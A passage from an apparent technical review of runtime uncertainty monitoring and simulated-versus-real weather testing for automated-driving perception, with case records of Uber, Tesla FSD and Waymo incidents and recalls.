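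| Answer and estimate | Brier score | Score of a constant estimate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, weather and other quality factors | 0.0661 | 0.0726 | 9% |
| Majority vote, the same factors | 0.0498 | 0.0526 | 5% |
| Majority vote, factors from the series added | 0.0356 | 0.0526 | 32% |

Information about weather, light, dirt and blur thus improved the estimates only a little. Most of the gain came from the consistency of the network's outputs. However, Groß and colleagues had trained the network on images with all nine deficits, so none of them was a known unknown. Information about rain may be much more useful for predicting the errors of a network that has never trained on rain.

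They also found that multiplying error probabilities over successive predictions gave estimates that were far too optimistic, more so than those of any other method in the study. If two successive answers each have an 8% chance of being wrong, multiplying gives a 0.64% chance that both are wrong. This assumes that the errors are independent, but the same dirt is on the lens in both images. The same objection would apply to a car that relies on an Enlil prediction because it has been the same for ten images in a row.

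The same applies to the calibration of the tree. The calibration set consisted of 392 series, each in 28 versions with different weather and with ten images per version. One series could therefore supply 280 images, more than the minimum for a leaf. A bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence requires at least 956 independent cases, even if none contains an error. The set has far more images than that, but only 392 series. The number of independent cases is probably somewhere between the two, so 99.9% overstates the confidence. However, the wrapper's estimates were not too low on the test images, which came from 392 other series.

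*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares uncertainty wrappers with conformal prediction and with the model's internal uncertainty estimate. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. Combining the wrapper with conformal prediction worked best for producing sets of possible answers. The people who develop wrappers ran all of these comparisons, so an independent test would strengthen the evidence.

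A related design uses a Bayesian network in place of the tree. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use hazard analysis and fault trees to choose the network's environmental conditions, and apply the network to an object detector for automated valet parking. It outputs an expected performance and a variance, so the car also gets an indication of how certain the estimate is.

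### How well anyone can know the rate of missed failures

Developers can use a wrapper as a monitor by setting a limit, such as flagging every output with a bound above 1%. They then need to estimate what share of the component's failures the monitor catches. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with stop signs. A component that overlooks 0.2% of them fails on about 200 of 100,000 test images. If the monitor flags 85 of these failures, it catches 42.5% in the test, but at 99.99% confidence developers can claim only that it catches at least about 30%. Only failures count towards this estimate, so developers need more test images to evaluate the monitor of a component that fails less often.

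Kläs and colleagues consider such a figure unobtainable in most cases for conditions outside the intended scope. Developers can draw a representative sample of German roads in the weather they planned for, but not of everything outside that scope. They can therefore measure how often a detector of unusual inputs raises false alarms, but not how often it misses an unusual input. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using one as a last line of defence. For a known unknown, developers can simulate as many failures as they need, but the measured rate of misses then applies only to simulated failures.

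### Relying on the detector's own uncertainty

Most detectors already attach a confidence to each object they report, so a car could reject those with low confidence without needing a behaviour model or a list of phenomena. *Defensive Perception* (2023) points out one difficulty, which is that a network's confidence does not necessarily fall when conditions change.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a rejection threshold chosen under one condition still works under another. Their detector finds cars in lidar data using four networks with the same design but different random starting weights. It has two uncertainty scores. One increases as the networks disagree more about a car's position and size, and the other is 1 minus their average confidence. For example, if three networks report a car with confidences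 of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth reports nothing, the second score is 1 − 2.4/4, or 0.4.

The car's planning software receives only the detections whose score is no higher than the threshold. The performance target limits the share of these detections that are wrong, averaged over frames (single lidar scans). Patel and Jung chose thresholds with a statistical procedure that keeps this share below the limit with 95% probability if later data resemble the data used to choose them. They then applied each threshold unchanged to another condition and computed a 95% interval for the share there. They counted the target as met if the whole interval was below the limit, missed if it was entirely above, and undecided otherwise.

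Patel and Jung examined changes between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between KITTI and a third driving dataset, nuScenes. At a limit of 1%, counting each frame as a separate piece of evidence, one threshold for disagreement failed on all five random divisions of the data when it was moved from the nuScenes detector to the KITTI detector. Two changes of distance led to failures on one and three of the five divisions, and rain led to none at this limit. At a looser limit of 10%, which they included only to explore the method, far distance and rain each caused failures on at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the scores.

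The result in rain shows that a good score can still lead to a missed target. With a threshold chosen in clear weather for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections was about 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. This happened even though the score separated right from wrong detections slightly better in rain, at 0.856 compared with 0.844 on a common measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The target was missed because the detector made more mistakes in rain. Before the threshold was applied, 42% of its detections were wrong in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather.

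As a simplified example, suppose a threshold accepts 10% of wrong detections and 50% of correct ones in any weather. Of 100 detections in clear weather, it accepts 3.3 wrong and 33.5 correct ones, so 9% of the accepted detections are wrong. Of 100 detections in rain, it accepts 4.2 wrong and 29 correct ones, and the share rises to 13%. In the actual data, the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames, which raised the average further. Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the change, because rainy and clear scenes also differed in location and traffic.

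Where a threshold kept to the 1% limit in a new condition, it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, and in some cases fewer than one in 10,000. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a threshold can meet any limit by rejecting nearly everything. Rejecting correct detections is the equivalent of a behaviour model's false alarms, but it may be worse, because it removes real cars from the information the planner receives, whereas a false alarm slows the car down.

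All of these outcomes treat frames as independent, although annotated nuScenes frames are only half a second apart. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided, all of them at the 10% limit, and in all 5 the target still applied. At 1%, the data could show neither that a transferred threshold met the target nor that it failed. The minimum number of error-free recordings follows from the formula for checking a random sample of training images for fog, solved for n:

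n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the limit and δ is the accepted probability of a wrong conclusion. With α = 1%, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent recordings (δ = 0.05), and testing it takes another 368 (δ = 0.025). The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 are in daylight rain. A wrapper needs a similar amount of data for each leaf where it sets a bound of this size.

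Patel and Jung suggest using either one cautious threshold for several conditions or a separate threshold for each. A separate threshold for rain requires a signal that it is raining, and errors in that signal count against the target. A wrapper's rain measurement or Enlil's estimate of the context could supply the signal, so a behaviour model could be combined with the detector's own score. None of the published experiments covered here compares the three designs on the same images or tests such a combination.

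The detector scores only the objects it detects, so no threshold on that score can recover a pedestrian it misses. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars whose detections must reach the planner. On nuScenes, the detections matched only 39.8% of the annotated cars even before any thresholding, in part because the count included distant or barely visible cars. Enlil's categories are based on recall, so they account for missed objects, but only as an average over many images and only for a phenomenon that somebody has named and simulated.

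## Tests in real weather and what they say about simulated conditions

Most of the losses described so far occurred in simulated weather. Enki draws its raindrops onto finished photographs, and Langford tried Enlil's raindrop model on only two photographs with real drops. An assurance case therefore also needs evidence that a detector losing 10 points of recall in simulated fog would lose about as many in real fog of the same density.

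Engineers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead testers. A simulator that is milder than reality gives false confidence because it doesn't expose failures that occur on the road. A harsher one gives false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that come from the simulator.

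Both errors carry over to behaviour models. Enlil counts a context as a general loss if overall recall falls by more than 5%. If real fog of a certain density lowers recall by 4% and the simulated version lowers it by 6%, the training label for that density is wrong. Even a model that had learned its labels perfectly would then raise false alarms in real fog of that density.

### Three ways to check simulated weather

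Researchers may check whether simulated images look realistic, whether training on them helps a detector in real weather, or whether a detector's performance drops as much on them as it does in real weather. An assurance case that cites recall in simulated fog depends on the third check, and success in the first two doesn't guarantee success in the third. For example, exaggerated fog could be very useful for training and still give a misleading estimate of how many pedestrians a detector will miss.

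Most studies of simulated weather report either how realistic it looks or whether training on it improves perception, both of which are easier to check. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the reality gap, 76% of which try to reduce it. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor agreement together with driving behaviour. Even these do not establish which differences between simulation and reality change whether a system passes a test.

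Average precision, which studies of detection in bad weather usually report according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), is also a poor fit for an assurance case. It summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds in one number, but a car uses only one threshold. If fog lowered the confidence of every detection by the same amount, average precision would stay the same, but more correct detections would fall below the car's threshold.

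### Whether the images look right

Generative models can now produce convincing images of bad weather. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used four generative image editors and two older rule-based libraries to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear daytime photographs. Three vision-language models judged whether the added conditions were convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged. They accepted 94.8% of the images from the best editor, Alibaba's Qwen, and 26.3% from the better library. They also accepted 93.3% of real rain photographs, so by this measure Qwen's images were about as convincing as real ones.

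The ranking is more reliable than these percentages. One judge accepted 75.9% of all the altered images and another only 43.8%, and no humans checked the verdicts.

When the judges rejected an image from Qwen or from OpenAI's editor, it was usually because the editor had changed the scene. This matters for testing because simulated tests reuse the labels of the clear photograph. If an editor erases a distant cyclist, the test records a missed detection even though the cyclist is no longer in the image. The rule-based libraries produced artificial-looking weather but did not change the scene.

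A text prompt such as "heavy rain" also does not specify a rainfall rate, so developers do not know which g their measured R(g) applies to. Ruck and colleagues leave this kind of control to future work. *RealWeather* (2026) presents a generative model of driving scenes that can combine dense snowfall with large puddles and matching reflections, but its only evidence for such combinations is example images.

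Simulated fog that looks more realistic to people may not train a better detector. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, asked 22 people to compare their fog simulator, Clear2Fog, with an older one on 20 scenes. The participants chose Clear2Fog in 93% of the 440 comparisons. Mohamed and Huang then trained detectors on fog from each simulator, followed by real fog. The detectors' average precision in real fog was 0.272 with Clear2Fog and 0.279 with the older simulator, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Both simulators used the same distance estimates, so the experiment tested only the colour and brightness of the fog.

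### Whether training on them helps

Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on 270,000 Waymo images in three versions: clear, with simulated fog at a visibility of 150 metres, and with simulated fog at visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. They tested the detectors on 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. Training on simulated fog alone did not improve average precision, which was 0.065 for the clear-weather detector and 0.063 and 0.059 for the other two.

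Fog is probably not the main reason for these low scores. The clear-weather detector averaged about 0.34 on clear Waymo images and 0.065 on the real foggy images, but the cameras and locations differed as well as the weather. A detector trained on only about 800 of the foggy images scored 0.255 on others from the same dataset, so many of the objects were visible enough to detect. Isolating the effect of fog requires comparing foggy images with clear ones from the same cameras on the same roads.

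The results for rain were better. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) reports that further training on rendered rain improved a detector's score by 14.9% on real rainy images from nuScenes and left its score in clear weather about the same.

Synthetic images can also fill gaps in an ODD that are unrelated to weather. Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues (2024), in *Filling the Gaps*, trained a detector to find people on the ground, so that a drone can check whether a landing site is clear. The drone was meant to fly at 4 to 103 metres, but they trained the detector only on photographs taken below 70 metres. Its average precision was 0.56 on other photographs from below 70 metres and 0.27 on photographs from above.

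Rüter and colleagues tried to close the gap with three kinds of synthetic images. Low-altitude photographs, shrunk and joined together, raised the score at altitudes above 70 metres to 0.44. Neither scenes from a game engine nor people cut out of aerial photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds helped much, and adding more of either sometimes lowered the score.

Training only on synthetic images and testing on 60 images from another dataset changed the ranking of the synthetic image types. Images with people pasted in worked best, game-engine scenes came close behind, and shrunken photographs scored about half as high as the pasted images. The shrunken photographs came from the same grassy park as the first test images, which probably explains much of their earlier success.

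This experiment is about training, but developers could use the same images to test whether simulated altitude predicts real performance. They would run the low-altitude detector on the shrunken photographs and see whether its score fell to about 0.27, as it did on real high-altitude photographs. Altitude is easier to simulate than weather, because shrinking a photograph has nearly the same effect as extra height, while weather changes an image in more complicated ways.

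### The same pedestrians in real and simulated fog

To compare losses directly, researchers need the same scene in clear air, in real fog of known density and in simulated fog of that density. A fog chamber makes this possible. Cerema, a French public research body, runs one called PAVIN, a 30-metre building where operators can set the visibility. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of an object's contrast remains.

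Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, built a small street scene there and had 100 pedestrians walk the same route in clear air and in fog with a visibility of 23 metres. They also added simulated fog to the clear images, using a standard formula:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−3d / V)

J is the brightness of a point in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. d is the distance to the point, and V is the visibility. The share of light that gets through, t, falls quickly with distance. When visibility is 23 metres, t is 29% at 9.5 metres and 10% at 18 metres. The fog clearly affected detection on a path about 18 metres away.

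The detector was YOLOv3, run on images from a stereo camera that also supplied the distances. Segonne and Duthon scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A detection counted only if its box and the labelled box shared at least 70% of their combined area. The losses in the table are derived from the published scores.

| Pedestrians | Clear air | Chamber fog | Simulated fog | Loss in chamber fog | Loss in simulated fog |
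|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Carrying nothing that changes their outline | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| With a small object | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| With a large object | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Real and simulated scores differ by roughly 10%, as Segonne and Duthon say, but an assurance case needs the loss in score caused by fog. Simulated fog caused about 1.7 times the loss that chamber fog did for all pedestrians, and twice the loss for pedestrians with a small object. Two scores can be close even when the losses are not, because much of any score comes from pedestrians that the detector finds with or without fog.

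The simulated fog was too strong, which is a safer error in a test than fog that is too weak. Segonne and Duthon suspect an error in A, which they took from the brightest tenth of each image's pixels. A small error in density would have a similar effect. In chamber fog, the score was 0.64 when the measured visibility was 24 to 26 metres and 0.50 when it was 19 to 21 metres, so the simulated fog lowered the score about as much as chamber fog with a few metres less visibility. This comparison is approximate because the frames at each visibility did not necessarily show the same pedestrians in the same places.

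The chamber also covers only short distances. By the formula, a pedestrian 18 metres away in 23-metre fog loses as much contrast as one 117 metres away in 150-metre fog. But the distant pedestrian is less than a sixth as tall in the image, so chamber tests don't show how well a detector finds someone who is both small and faint.

*Worsening Perception* (2021) reports the opposite pattern with drops on a lens. It added simulated drops to real camera images and to images from a robot simulator. Scores on the two sets differed by about 8 percentage points but fell at the same rate as the drops got worse. Because both sets had the same artificial drops, the result supports the use of simulated street scenes but gives little evidence that simulated drops affect perception as real ones do.

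The paper proposes connecting the artificial drops with real ones by measuring the loss with real drops and choosing the simulator setting that produces the same loss. This is a sensible way to calibrate a simulator, but it makes the two losses equal by design. A proper test would use the calibrated setting to predict the loss of a second detector.

### The same roads in clear and bad weather

Researchers can also record the same road twice, once in clear weather and once in bad conditions. *ACDC* (2021) introduced the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which has about 1,000 images each of fog, rain, snow and night from Switzerland. *BTSeg* (2023) describes how GPS is used to match each image approximately with a clear-weather image of the same place. With labels for both images, developers could measure how much performance drops in real fog and compare that with the drop when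 they add simulated fog to the clear image. However, the dataset originally had labels only for the bad-weather images. Cars and pedestrians also differ between the two visits, so the comparison works best for fixed objects such as roads and buildings.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used ACDC to test whether models rank in the same order in simulated weather as in real weather. They tested segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. The models were all trained on clear images of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The researchers then correlated the models' scores on degraded Cityscapes images with their scores on ACDC. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

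| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 degradations | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated degradations are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. That is reasonable for snow, but the result for fog is poor. Simulated frost predicted how models rank in real fog better than simulated fog did, so developers can't assume that the simulation named after a condition is the best substitute for it.

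Even a perfect correlation between scores in simulated and real weather would not show how closely the simulation matches the real loss in performance. Suppose three models score 80, 75 and 70 in clear weather, 75, 70 and 65 in simulated fog, and 60, 55 and 50 in real fog. The correlation between simulated and real scores is 1, but the real loss is four times the simulated one. A generally better model also tends to score higher on any set of images, which would produce some correlation even if the simulated weather were quite unlike real weather.

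Detector rankings can also change with the weather. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added simulated weather to 7,481 KITTI images and tested three detectors. YOLO11s had the best score in clear weather and RT-DETR-L the worst. In one combination of fog and low light, the order reversed. They also mapped the combinations in which each detector met a minimum score. For three kinds of weather at nine levels each, they needed about 69 tests on average instead of the 729 needed to test every combination.

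At their fixed test budgets, only 23 of 9,120 predictions for conditions between the tested levels fell on the wrong side of the limit. This precision applies to the simulated weather. If the simulated fog is too strong, as it was in Segonne and Duthon's comparison, the map puts the limit at too low a density of real fog. Li and colleagues say it remains open whether the limits carry over to natural weather on a new route. The gap between simulated and real weather would also have to be measured separately for each detector, since the three detectors responded so differently to the same images.

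Real test sets are often too small to show whether a simulation predicts the right loss of recall. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites Foggy Driving, which has 101 images, as an example. If it has about three objects per image, as Mohamed and Huang's foggy set does, it contains roughly 300 objects. Suppose recall is 88% in clear weather and 80% in fog, with 300 objects in each condition. The 95% interval for the 8-point loss then runs from about 2 to 14 points, so simulated losses of 4 and 12 points would both fall within it. With Mohamed and Huang's 3,362 objects, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 10 points, provided the objects were independent.

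### Lidar and artificial rain

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, on its way to the object and back. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) models this by multiplying each return by exp(−2αR), where R is the distance and α is about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, an object 30 metres away returns less than 3% of its usual signal. The fog also reflects some light, and if that echo is stronger than the object's, the simulator moves the point closer to the sensor. In the paper's comparison with a real foggy scene, both the simulated and real data show a similar half circle of false points around the car. This supports the physics, but the comparison only checks how the data looks and doesn't measure how much worse a detector performs.

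Rain chambers also need checking. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from the German test site CARISSMA, where a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31. A manufacturer who relied on the setting would claim that a detector tolerates much heavier rain than it was tested in.

Xia and colleagues measured the rain at 45 points in a test area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres in another facility. At a single setting, the average rate ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour depending on the path through the area. Compared with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, many of the drops were too small and fell too slowly. For the same rainfall rate, small, slow drops block more light because more of them are in the air at once. Artificial rain can therefore block too much light for its rainfall rate, even when that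 rate is too low.

To check the effect on a lidar, they placed a dummy 20 metres away and compared the number and brightness of the returns with those in 728 samples from real rain. Both settings used the same type of sensor and dummy. On this basis they selected two paths as reasonable substitutes for natural rain of about 8 and 12 millimetres per hour. This careful comparison of sensor signals involved no learned component, so a detector might still react differently to two signals with the same number of points and average brightness.

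### Why simulated and real losses differ

The fog formula assumes that fog is equally dense everywhere and treats scattered light as a uniform veil. In real fog, light can scatter several times before it reaches the camera. In *SWEET*, Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin (2023) compared simple formulas with a simulation that traces individual light paths and found differences in contrast that could strongly affect obstacle detection. The formula also needs the distance to every point. Mohamed and Huang found that one method of estimating these distances placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 metres away, which would make the sky too clear in the simulated fog.

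Simulated drops on the lens lack the light that real drops gather from outside the frame, such as from the sky or a headlight. Spray is also difficult to simulate because tyres throw it up behind a moving vehicle, so it is thickest around the vehicle ahead, and its amount depends on speed and on how much water is on the road. A simulation that spreads rain evenly over the image would therefore obscure the wrong parts of the scene.

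Wet roads change the image even after the rain has stopped. They reflect headlights and traffic lights, and they can show an upside-down copy of a car. Adding falling streaks to a photograph of a dry road doesn't reproduce these reflections, so a test with this simulated rain may hide objects correctly but miss the false detections that reflections can cause.

People also behave differently in bad weather. Mohamed and Huang note that there are usually fewer vehicles and pedestrians in fog, so a detector's average score can change only because the mix of objects has changed. Drivers may slow down and switch on their lights, and pedestrians put up umbrellas.

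A transformation function that adds rain to a clear photograph doesn't add umbrellas, and Segonne and Duthon's results show how much this could matter. In clear air, carrying a large object, such as an open umbrella, a cardboard box or a snowboard, lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.48. Fog lowered it by only 0.10 for pedestrians carrying nothing bulky. Some of the drop from large objects came from detections that covered only the person, because the labelled box included the object. With a more lenient requirement of 50% overlap, large objects still lowered the score by 0.10 and fog by 0.04.

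## Investigations and recalls of vehicles on public roads

Authorities investigate some of the crashes on public roads, and their records help show whether the makers had already listed the conditions that cause trouble there. Experiments can't answer this because researchers choose the conditions they test, whether in simulation or in a fog chamber. Besides known unknowns and unknown unknowns, the records can reveal known weaknesses, where the maker already knew of a harmful effect but kept the vehicles on the road.

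Two US agencies produce most of these records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and publishes findings on their causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects in vehicles already in use and can demand documents from manufacturers. When a manufacturer recalls vehicles, it files a report with NHTSA that gives its own account of what happened.

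### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An experimental automated system was driving, with a human operator on board to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

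The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the sensors had picked her up in time despite the darkness. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians outside crossings.

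About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was concerned about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

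### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers of such systems to report certain crashes that occur while the system is in use. On 17 October 2024, the agency opened an investigation into FSD because of four of these reports. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had entered an area where visibility was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

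The fatal crash happened in November 2023 in Rimrock, Arizona. CBT News reports that the victim, a 71-year-old woman, had got out of her vehicle after a rear-end collision, and that the Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the first of two letters to Tesla, describes sun glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common". It defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. This mostly excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. The investigation therefore provides little information about rain, which many of the simulation studies cover.

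Tesla had considered poor visibility long before the fatal crash. In mid-2021, it began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and it developed software to detect when the camera images were no longer clear enough and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system. Much like one of Langford's behaviour models, it has to judge from the sensor input whether perception is still reliable, so the investigation is partly about how such a monitor performs in traffic.

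By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Its second document with the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD's camera monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

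Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA moved the case to its second stage, an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents that may be related. At that point the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

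### What NHTSA wants to know about the monitor

In the second letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), many of NHTSA's requests are for evidence that an assurance case would need anyway.

| What an assurance case has to establish | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Whether the phenomenon was in the training data | The number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the monitor |
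| How the phenomenon affects perception | The greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with fog density or visibility where Tesla has them |
| Which conditions the monitor misses | A description of any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise |
| How quickly the monitor reacts | The time from the first appearance of the obscured view to recognition, and from detection to an alert |
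| How often the monitor is wrong | Counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions, with the alarm threshold |

The request for detection distances in fog of a stated density is close to a request for R(g), the measured performance in a given context. If Tesla has no such figures, it has to provide comparable test data. If it has neither, it has to explain how and why it expects performance in fog to differ from performance in ideal conditions. Such an explanation would suggest that fog was still a known unknown.

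NHTSA also asked how Tesla balances false alarms against missed failures. It asked Tesla to list the changes made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any resulting increase in missed detections. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any study of the effect on drivers. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also take longer to notice a correct one.

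NHTSA also asked for the test records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Its contents are not public.

Tesla's public statements raise a separate problem. The letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and a company post that it can drive in "whiteout conditions". NHTSA asked whether each was accurate. In its first letter, the agency had suspected that drivers did not realise they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use the system. A driver who believes such posts has no reason to switch FSD off in fog, so the engineers' knowledge of that limit may not protect anyone.

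NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September 2026 for eight of its 24 answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on each crash. The answers on training examples, performance in fog and unrecognisable conditions kept their original deadline of 12 August. In early December 2026, the investigation still appeared to be open, with no recall.

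### Waymo on flooded roads

Waymo's taxis have no drivers, so they must handle difficult conditions themselves or avoid them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit where flood water was too deep to cross. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected potentially impassable flood water and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and Electrek (2026) reports that Waymo recovered it days later.

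Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems because they all ran software with the same fault. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive if there was a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. In May it was still developing a permanent remedy.

In this case the car detected the flood water correctly, and the fault lay in what it did next. A behaviour model that perfectly predicted how well the car detected flood water would therefore have given no cause for concern. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so its report doesn't explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it. One possible reason is that the developers had to weigh the risk of entering the water against the danger of stopping on a fast road.

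Electrek also mentions a flood-related incident in San Antonio about two weeks earlier. Waymo's chronology, which begins on 20 April, omits it. If Waymo's engineers had already worked out what happened in that incident, they knew of the weakness before the car ended up in the creek.

### Roadworks, barriers and school buses

The second Waymo recall of 2026 shows that a manufacturer can address one form of a condition and then encounter another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned motorway roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detect and respond to closures.

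On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes closed for active roadworks. Waymo says the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The company again restricted motorway driving and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, all its driverless vehicles had new software that recognises roadworks better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be driving through them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a closed section.

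Any reasonable list of driving conditions would include motorway roadworks, but recognising a ramp sign and recognising a row of cones are different problems, so fixing one gave little assurance about the other. In Langford's terms, the developers had identified the phenomenon but had not covered enough of its contexts.

An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles and concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo cars had hit such barriers 16 times between 2022 and 2024, without injuring anyone, and Waymo had already corrected the software when it filed the recall. A chain across a car park entrance is easy to foresee, but it is thin and hangs in the air, so it may be hard for a sensor to detect.

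A car can start to mishandle a condition that it previously handled correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. The starting date suggests that the August release introduced the fault. If so, test results for school buses that were correct in July would have been out of date a month later.

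### Sorting the cases

The next table sets out how much the records establish about what each maker knew before the incident.

| Case | Had the maker considered the condition? | Had it measured the effect? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian outside a crossing (Uber) | The design made no allowance for it | No sign of it | Familiar condition left out of the design |
| Glare, fog and dust (Tesla) | Yes, by 2021 | Not public | Known unknown or known weakness |
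| Flooded road (Waymo) | Yes, the software detected flood water | Not stated | Known weakness if Waymo had understood the earlier incident, otherwise unsettled |
| Ramp closures, April 2026 (Waymo) | Very probably | Not stated | Unsettled |
| Gaps between cones, May 2026 (Waymo) | Roadworks yes, gaps between cones unclear | Not stated | Known weakness, partly repaired |
| Chains and gates (Waymo) | Not stated | Only through the collisions | Known weakness by the later collisions |
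| School bus (Waymo) | Yes, the car slowed for the bus | Not stated | New fault in a familiar condition |

None of these cases is clearly an unknown unknown. The Uber case comes closest, because the record does not show whether the engineers had discussed pedestrians outside crossings and postponed the matter or had never raised it. Either way, they knew that people cross roads there. Madala and Do would call this an unknown known, something that engineers know about and leave out. The one-second delay before braking was a known weakness, because Uber chose it and relied on the operator to make up for it.

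Whether the Tesla case involved a known unknown depends on what is in the documents that NHTSA has requested. Glare and dust were known unknowns if Tesla built the monitor without measuring how much they reduce detection. If it had measured the loss and found it serious, it left a known weakness in place. The distinction matters less after June 2024, because Tesla was by then working on an update to the monitor and had at least some reason to think it needed one.

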